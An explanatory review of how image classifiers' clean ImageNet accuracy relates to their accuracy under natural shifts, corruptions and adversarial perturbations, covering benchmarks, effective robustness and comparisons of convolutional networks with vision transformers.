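# Clean accuracy and robustness across image model families

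## Clean accuracy, robustness and the model families compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "radiator". Researchers usually rank classifiers by clean accuracy, the share of test images a model labels correctly when those images are unaltered and collected in the same way as the training images. Pictures in real use differ from those test images because cameras shake, fog comes in, users upload drawings instead of photographs, or attackers edit the pixels to force a mistake. Robustness is the general term for how well a classifier handles such changes. If one model beats another on ordinary test images, will it also do better on changed ones?

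Models can keep nearly the same accuracy ranking when the test images change. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs by the procedure used to build a standard test set. Every model they tested lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. Corrupting the images, however, can change the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested networks on photographs that they had blurred, covered in noise or otherwise corrupted. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, made fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on the clean photographs (27.6% against 30.2%) but did worse on the corrupted ones.

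Both experiments use ImageNet, as does most work on the question. The standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus a validation set of 50,000 that researchers use as the test set. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label. It counts all errors equally, even those between very similar classes such as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier.

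### How a convolution and an attention layer process an image

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the model as a grid with three numbers, for red, green and blue, at each of 50,176 positions. A convolutional network processes this grid with small filters, which might each cover three by three pixels. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the same set of weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. Each later layer does the same to the grids from the layer before, so a single number deep in the network depends on a wide area of the photograph.

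Because of this design, even an untrained network combines neighbouring pixels first (locality), and when an object moves across the photograph, the network's response moves with it (translation equivariance).

A vision transformer has much less of this built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. Their model cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image yields 224 × 224 / 256 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The model puts an extra "class token" at the front, adds a learned position vector to each token, and uses the class token's final state to classify the image.

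An attention layer then lets the tokens exchange information. From each token it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the values averaged with those weights. In matrix form, with d the length of a key,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

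Attention weighs every pair of tokens, so a patch in the top left corner can draw on one in the bottom right in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them. The model uses patches instead of pixels as tokens to limit the number of pairs. With 197 tokens there are about 39,000 pairs; with one token per pixel there would be 2.5 billion.

The transformer needs more training data because, although the image is already cut into patches, it has to learn from scratch which patches are next to each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, it scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, but that it scored higher than they did after training on 14 to 300 million images. Even then, the margin could be small. After pretraining on the same 300 million images, their ViT-L/16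 reached 87.76% on ImageNet and a very large ResNet reached 87.54%. Such a small difference in clean accuracy gives little reason to prefer either family, which is part of why comparisons of their robustness attracted so much attention.

### The models and their training

Six names recur in the comparisons.

- ResNet is the standard convolutional network, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output so that very deep stacks can train; ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters.
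- ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ResNet that its designers modernised with choices borrowed from transformers, such as larger filters, while leaving out attention.
- ViT is the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in sizes from 86 million parameters (Base) to 632 million (Huge), where a suffix such as /16 gives the patch size.
- DeiT is a ViT with a training procedure that works on ImageNet alone; the small version, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters and so makes a natural partner for ResNet-50.
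- Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows of patches and shifts the windows from layer to layer, which restores some locality.
- CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give matching pairs similar vectors; its image half can be a ResNet or a ViT.

The models compared tend to differ in more than architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-Base more than three times its size, using different training data, training lengths and augmentation. Any of these differences could have affected robustness.

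A training recipe is the optimizer, schedule, augmentation and regularization used to train a model, as distinct from its architecture and data. Augmentation randomly edits the training images. For example, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another.

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before adapting the model to the task of interest. Common choices are ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and JFT, a private Google dataset of 303 million images. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained weights further on the task itself. For a ViT, this involves replacing the last layer with one that has an output for each class of the new task.

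CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the target dataset. It turns each class name into a text vector, compares the image's vector with all of them and returns the name whose vector is nearest.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or internal signals, often with a loss that grows as the student's class probabilities differ more from the teacher's. Adversarial training searches for the image changes that most increase the model's loss, and trains the model on the altered images.

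### Natural shifts, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make their main distinction between natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which use existing images that have been processed to test robustness.

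Natural shifts reduce accuracy because a classifier can rely on cues that merely correlate with the label. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the label well, but it is misleading when a sea turtle is on a beach.

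Corruptions such as noise, blur and compression belong to the synthetic side. So do adversarial perturbations, but the two test different things. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. For a classifier f, a set C of corruptions and labelled images (x, y), it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions with a worst case. In the form that experiments usually aim at, it is

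$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where δ is the change to the pixels and ε the limit on its size. An image counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the model fail. With the common limit of 4/255, each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, may move by at most 4, which people hardly notice.

Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run a search program, called an attack, and report the model's accuracy under it. That figure is an upper bound because a better attack can lower it. Two adversarial accuracies are comparable only under the same attack and the same limit on δ.

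### The test sets

ImageNetV2 is the mildest natural shift. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new images uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as ImageNet's and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with ResNet-152 dropping from 78.3% to 67.0%. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, since they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed much of the drop to statistical bias in how the set was built and put the remaining drop at about 3.6 points. The set exists in several versions, and *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) uses the "Matched Frequency" version. With 10,000 images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point either way, so small differences between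 models on ImageNetV2 are unreliable.

ObjectNet's makers varied how objects appear by having crowd workers photograph them under instructions that controlled background, rotation and viewpoint (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). Researchers score models on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Taori and colleagues mention a critic who found problems with ObjectNet's labels but still saw a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

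Two further test sets change the style of the images. ImageNet-Sketch, built by Wang and colleagues, matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale but consists of images that look like hand-drawn sketches. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and embroideries. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so the change in style is large for a model trained on ImageNet. The two sets are not independent evidence, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

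ImageNet-R is also not necessarily a distribution shift for a model trained on data other than ImageNet. A large convolutional network's error on it fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, and Instagram contains a lot of artwork. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, without examining those images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that model.

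ImageNet-A needs the most care in a comparison of model families. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures for 200 classes and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then removed some of the pictures showing the most common confusions and picked the final 7,500 by hand. The dragonfly class went from 81,413 pictures to 8,925 after the ResNet filter and 80 in the final dataset.

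The name is a little misleading. No one altered these pictures, so ImageNet-A tests robustness to a natural shift, not adversarial robustness in the sense above. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on it from 2.17% to 1.68%.

The selection handicaps ResNets. The two filtering networks score about zero by construction, and a newly trained ResNet-50, with the same architecture and much the same data, repeats most of their mistakes. It scores 2.17%, compared with 19.0% for DeiT-S and roughly 90% for graduate students. Some of the difference between the new ResNet-50 and DeiT-S must come from the choice of filter, and a matching set filtered with a transformer would help to show how much.

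The filter cannot fully explain the gap, though. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design that was not used in the filtering, also scored only around 2%, while Res2Net-50, which keeps a ResNet backbone, reached 14.6%. The training recipe also matters, since DeiT uses Mixup, which alone raised a ResNet-50's score from 2.17% to 6.6%. An ImageNet-A gap between a ResNet and a transformer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of attention unless another test set shows the same gap.

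The remaining two sets contain processed versions of the ordinary validation images. Stylized-ImageNet replaces their local textures with textures from artworks but keeps the overall shapes. It fits the definition of a corruption, but it is meant to test whether a model relies on texture or shape.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity each. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

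### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others: fog hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E stands for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f .$$

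Papers report mCE as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A related measure, relative mCE, subtracts the clean error from each error rate before dividing, so it counts only the extra mistakes that corruption causes. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the change from AlexNet to ResNet on this measure negligible, and even suggest that robustness in itself had declined.

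ImageNet-C figures from different papers often cannot be compared directly because the papers calculate them differently. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports mean accuracy over 19 corruption types, including four extra ones, and does not divide by AlexNet's error. Bai and colleagues report an mCE of 57.9 for their ResNet-50, while the ResNet-50 that scored 76.7 has a clean accuracy within a point of theirs. Their figure is probably an average error that was not divided by AlexNet's.

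A model's robustness score also depends on the mix of corruptions in the benchmark. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with robustness to the other. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, so a model's resistance to noise may count three times in its score.

### When "more robust" depends on the measure

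Suppose a shift such as fog lowers model A's accuracy from 80% to 50% and model B's from 70% to 45%. A is still more accurate on the foggy images, so it is the better choice for foggy roads. But B lost 25 points while A lost 30, and B kept 64% of its original accuracy while A kept 62.5%, which gives some reason to think B's design is less sensitive to fog.

The same reversal appears in published results. The table lists the invented pair alongside three versions of ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R, with the published error rates converted to accuracies.

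| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | Points lost | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 80.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| B (invented) | 70.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training cut the loss in accuracy from clean images to renditions by 12.5 points and raised the share of clean accuracy retained. But the adversarially trained model classified fewer renditions correctly than the ordinary ResNet-50, and the loss shrank because clean accuracy fell even further. DeepAugment and AugMix, which train on heavily distorted images, reduced the loss almost as much by raising accuracy on renditions.

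The clean figures in those three rows cover only the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on all 1,000 classes, and subtracting its ImageNet-R accuracy of 36.1% from that would make the loss look like 40 points instead of 56. Any comparison on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet needs a clean score on the same classes.

Points lost and share retained both favor models with low clean accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, loses nothing under any shift. Accuracy under shift instead favors models with high clean accuracy, since a model may score well on it just by being more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues therefore prefer effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that a baseline trend predicts from the model's clean accuracy.

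## What hundreds of ImageNet models show about accuracy under shift

Measuring effective robustness requires a baseline trend fitted to many models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. They found that clean accuracy closely predicts accuracy under most natural shifts, and that few methods meant to improve robustness raise a model's accuracy under shift above what its clean accuracy predicts.

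The models fall into three groups. The 78 standard models were trained on ImageNet's usual training set with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 had some robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or unusual augmentation, and 30 were trained on much more data. These published counts add up to 194, ten fewer than the total. The standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a convolutional design from 2019. The testbed predates the vision transformer, so the original result covers only convolutional networks.

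Seven of the test conditions are natural shifts. Three of these are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the other four come from scoring two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, in two ways each. The easier score uses one frame per clip, while the stricter one counts a clip as wrong if the model misclassifies any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Nearly all the remaining conditions are corruptions at various severities, plus stylized images and adversarial attacks.

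### Effective and relative robustness

Plotting accuracy under shift against clean accuracy gives a nearly straight line if both axes use a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy x is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(x/(1 − x)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. The baseline is

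$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept that best fit the standard models. Effective robustness is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept −0.6. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.786, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 68.7% under the shift. If the model scores 75% instead, its effective robustness is +6.3 points. The table adds two models that lie exactly on the line.

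| Invented model | Clean accuracy (%) | Predicted under shift (%) | Observed under shift (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 70.0 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 0 | 80.2 |
| On the line | 80.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 | 85.9 |
| Above the line | 80.0 | 68.7 | 75.0 | +6.3 | 93.8 |

Neither of the first two models has effective robustness, yet the first retains 80% of its clean accuracy and the second 86%. On this line, the retained share rises with clean accuracy, so a model with a higher share may be more accurate without being more robust. Inconsistent terminology makes this easy to miss. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean the retained share, and notes that this departs from the original definition.

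Effective robustness can mislead too. Suppose someone made the 75% model by modifying an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy. On the same line, the original would score 83.2% under shift, so the modification cost 8.2 points there even though it produced a positive effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the modified model f′ directly with the model f it came from:

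$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f).$$

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" proposes that a useful intervention should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Adversarial training usually failed this test on the stricter video score. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. These models were steadier from frame to frame than their clean accuracy predicted, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still got more clips right.

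### How well the line fits, and which models leave it

The line fits best on ImageNetV2, where r², the share of the variation the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. On ObjectNet, r² is 0.95. On single frames from the video datasets, it is 0.95 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

A line with a high r² may still fail to separate two similar models. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict accuracy under shift, includes a case where a few low-accuracy outliers raise r² even though the linear relation is weak. The ImageNet line is much more convincing, but it also covers a wide range of accuracy, from AlexNet at 57% to models above 80%. Two ordinary ResNet-50s in the testbed, with clean accuracies of 76.13% and 76.14%, had effective robustness of −0.77 and −0.36 points on ImageNetV2. Differences of less than half a point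 are therefore hard to interpret.

Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the line had extra training data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the line, and four ResNeXt models (a variant of ResNet) trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.3 to 1.6 points above it. EfficientNet-L2, trained with Google's JFT images, scored 1.1 points above it, so its accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6.

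More data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT images scored −0.23, and five models from Google's BiT family, trained on ImageNet-21k, all fell below the line, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. They also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and others on subsets of its classes. The smaller sets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This fits the idea that more images of the same kind move a model along the line, but the experiment could only shrink ImageNet, so it provides little evidence about datasets hundreds of times larger.

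Changes of style leave more room for improvement. On ImageNet-R, extra data added up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, though the gains again varied widely between models. DeepAugment with AugMix added 11.2 points without extra data. One adversarially trained model with a modified architecture reached 22.7 points and also had positive relative robustness (5.7 points). Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost accuracy on renditions, so the benefit of adversarial training on this dataset depends on the model.

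ImageNet-A departs from the linear trend in a different way. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that point, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute most of this bend to how the images were filtered, and fit a separate line on each side. Fitting one line through all the models would give many recent ones a large effective robustness that comes from the choice of images.

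### Corruptions as a stand-in for natural shifts

Taori and colleagues found that, among models outside the standard group, robustness to corrupted images, which are easy to make, was a poor predictor of effective robustness to natural shifts. The correlation was only 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08.

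The two video collections are a partial exception. Corruption robustness had correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 with effective robustness on their single frames, perhaps because video frames often contain blur and compression, though Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. Robustness to an individual corruption can also be a better predictor than the average over all corruptions. Effective robustness to changes in brightness, measured on the published ImageNet-C files, had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness was still slightly below the ImageNetV2 line, at −0.28, so the correlation does not show how to train better models.

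Corruptions may be more useful for finding the images on which a given model will fail. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers on pictures that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they took the clean images it got right and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under corruption. Testing only the 20% with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image instead found 58% and 36%. These results are consistent with the weak correlations above, which concern differences between models.

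### The line beyond ImageNet

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern is by evaluating more than 3,000 trained models on several datasets. The models included vision transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. Their plots use the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale but is based on the normal distribution.

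Many of the tests start from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The table gives the fit for some of the shifts.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog corruption | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
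| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues list all of these as linear trends, though 0.536 is a loose fit. On CIFAR-10.2 they also varied model size, regularization, training time and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the set. These changes moved the models along the line. Because models built and trained in such different ways fall on one line, a new architecture seems unlikely to gain effective robustness on a shift like this one merely by being more accurate.

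The effect of pretraining depended on the dataset. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images ended up on the same line as models trained from scratch, but higher up. On the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models learn to handle varied camera angles from ImageNet, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. They also mention concurrent work in which pretrained models lost effective robustness during fine-tuning.

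The linear trend between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift does not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset that tests whether models can detect breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital they have never seen. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The trend also does not hold for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where R² fell to 0.44.

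### A simple model of why lines appear

Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for both the lines and some of the breaks. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and represents the images of each class as a cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance κ in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ.

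A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its clean accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Substituting the shifted centre and spread gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})+\frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier, with slope α/γ. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's direction θ lines up with Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is typically of order 1/√d. All the classifiers then fall close to one line.

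This argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. An attacker breaks this independence by choosing Δ after seeing the model, which is one reason adversarial robustness need not follow clean accuracy. Pretraining data can also break it by containing information about Δ, so pretrained models may lie above the line.

The argument also holds only if the clouds keep their shape. Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, but real images vary much more in some directions than others, so the noise changes the shape of their distribution. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence for this one explanation. The rest of the model is far simpler than photographs and deep networks, so it shows how lines can arise but doesn't establish that ImageNet's line arises this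 way.

### When clean accuracy and accuracy under shift move in opposite directions

A plot with widely scattered points, like the one for Camelyon17, can hide a trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). For most of the ten networks, the retrained versions that did better on the hospitals in the training data did worse on the new one.

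These ordinary models covered only a narrow range of clean accuracies. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. The downward trend then became obvious, though in some networks it followed an initial rise. When they instead pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, the trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as in earlier research.

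Their explanation is the same as for the sea turtles and tortoises. The more a model relies on a misleading background, the higher its clean accuracy and the lower its accuracy under shift. Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where adding one misleading feature lowers the error on the original data and raises it on the shifted data.

Inverse patterns between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. People who train models commonly keep the version with the best clean accuracy. On such datasets, this discards the versions that do best under shift, so researchers who select models this way cannot discover the trade-off.

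None of this overturns the ImageNet result. Teney and colleagues treat ImageNetV2 as a mild shift and say that larger shifts make misleading features more common. They also say that the frequency of inverse relations is hard to estimate. Still, the evidence makes it risky to assume that accuracy under shift will rise with clean accuracy on a new dataset, particularly when the shift is large.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

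More recent work still finds that classifiers with higher clean accuracy tend to be more accurate under shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts whose strength increases gradually. Larger models scored better under these shifts, but after removing the effect of clean accuracy with a partial correlation, *CNS-Bench* concludes that the improvement came from better clean accuracy rather than parameter count. Models with the same training data and similar sizes but different architectures also lost different amounts of accuracy. Those differences alone do not establish a difference in effective robustness, because the models' clean accuracies could differ too.

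Clean accuracy is a poorer guide to out-of-distribution detection, a related task in which a model must recognize that an image belongs to none of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models trained in different ways. Up to 76.19% clean accuracy, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, more accurate models tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so higher clean accuracy told little about detection. This doesn't contradict the line, which concerns the accuracy of labels.

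### Choosing a baseline for models with different training data

All the ImageNet results above use ImageNet accuracy as the clean score. This is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, but much less so for a model trained on captioned web pictures, such as CLIP, the best-known outlier above the ImageNet line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of clean score can reverse the conclusion about a model's robustness.

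One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. It also built a YFCC test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. When the same ImageNetV2 scores were plotted against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. In both plots, the models that looked more robust had been trained on a different dataset from the one used to measure clean accuracy. This lowered their clean accuracy, so the baseline predicted too low an ImageNetV2 accuracy for them.

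As a remedy, Shi and colleagues predict accuracy under shift from both clean scores at once. If x is accuracy on the first reference set and y accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

which is a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two, and repeated the exercise with LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The ImageNet models start below zero because here the single line, too, is fitted to all the models together.

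| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Adding a second predictor always improves a fit at least slightly, so the better fit alone is weak evidence. The size of the improvement is more persuasive. On ImageNet-R, R² for the LAION comparison rose from 0.216 to 0.982. The plane also gave more accurate predictions for models left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6, though the error on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points.

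The effect does not depend on captions either. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but only 0.6 points when both references were used.

A reasonable objection to the remedy is that LAION accuracy is itself a result of training on LAION. If the web images in that test set include drawings, the second reference already measures some of the skill that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test, and controlling for it removes a real benefit of the data from the score. Shi and colleagues assume that their two reference sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and acknowledge that the usual shifted sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web collections. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark designed for such models, also calls the extent of their generalization underexplored.

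When ImageNet is the only reference, a positive score means that a model handles the shift better than ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy, whatever the cause. When YFCC is added as a reference, a positive score means that the model does better than its accuracy on the two kinds of training data would predict. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) use only ImageNet as the reference and also report the retained share. They acknowledge that the CLIP models' advantage disappears in the analysis that also uses YFCC.

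The two-reference method can also be hard to apply, because it requires a test set that matches each model's training data, and some companies keep that data private. Shi and colleagues do not intend it to replace the single line for models that share a training set. For a convolutional network and a transformer both trained only on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is still the natural baseline.

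## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S with matched training

The baseline predicts the same accuracy under shift for two ImageNet-trained models with the same clean accuracy, so any difference in their actual scores is a difference in effective robustness. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are similar in size, and after 100 epochs of training on ImageNet they had nearly the same clean accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%. DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted and stylized images, even when both used the same training recipe, but it had no lasting advantage under adversarial attack. Redesigned ResNets later matched or beat DeiT-S on most of the shifted test sets without using attention.

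### The 2021 claims that transformers are more robust

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs and ResNets that were pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used models that other researchers had trained.

Whether ViTs were more robust than ResNets depended on the pretraining data. After pretraining on JFT, ViTs outperformed ResNets on most corruptions, on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A. With ImageNet alone, ViTs did worse than ResNets of comparable size on corruptions and renditions, and making the ViTs larger did not help. Clean accuracy followed a similar pattern, so some of the ViTs' advantage after large-scale pretraining may come from higher overall accuracy.

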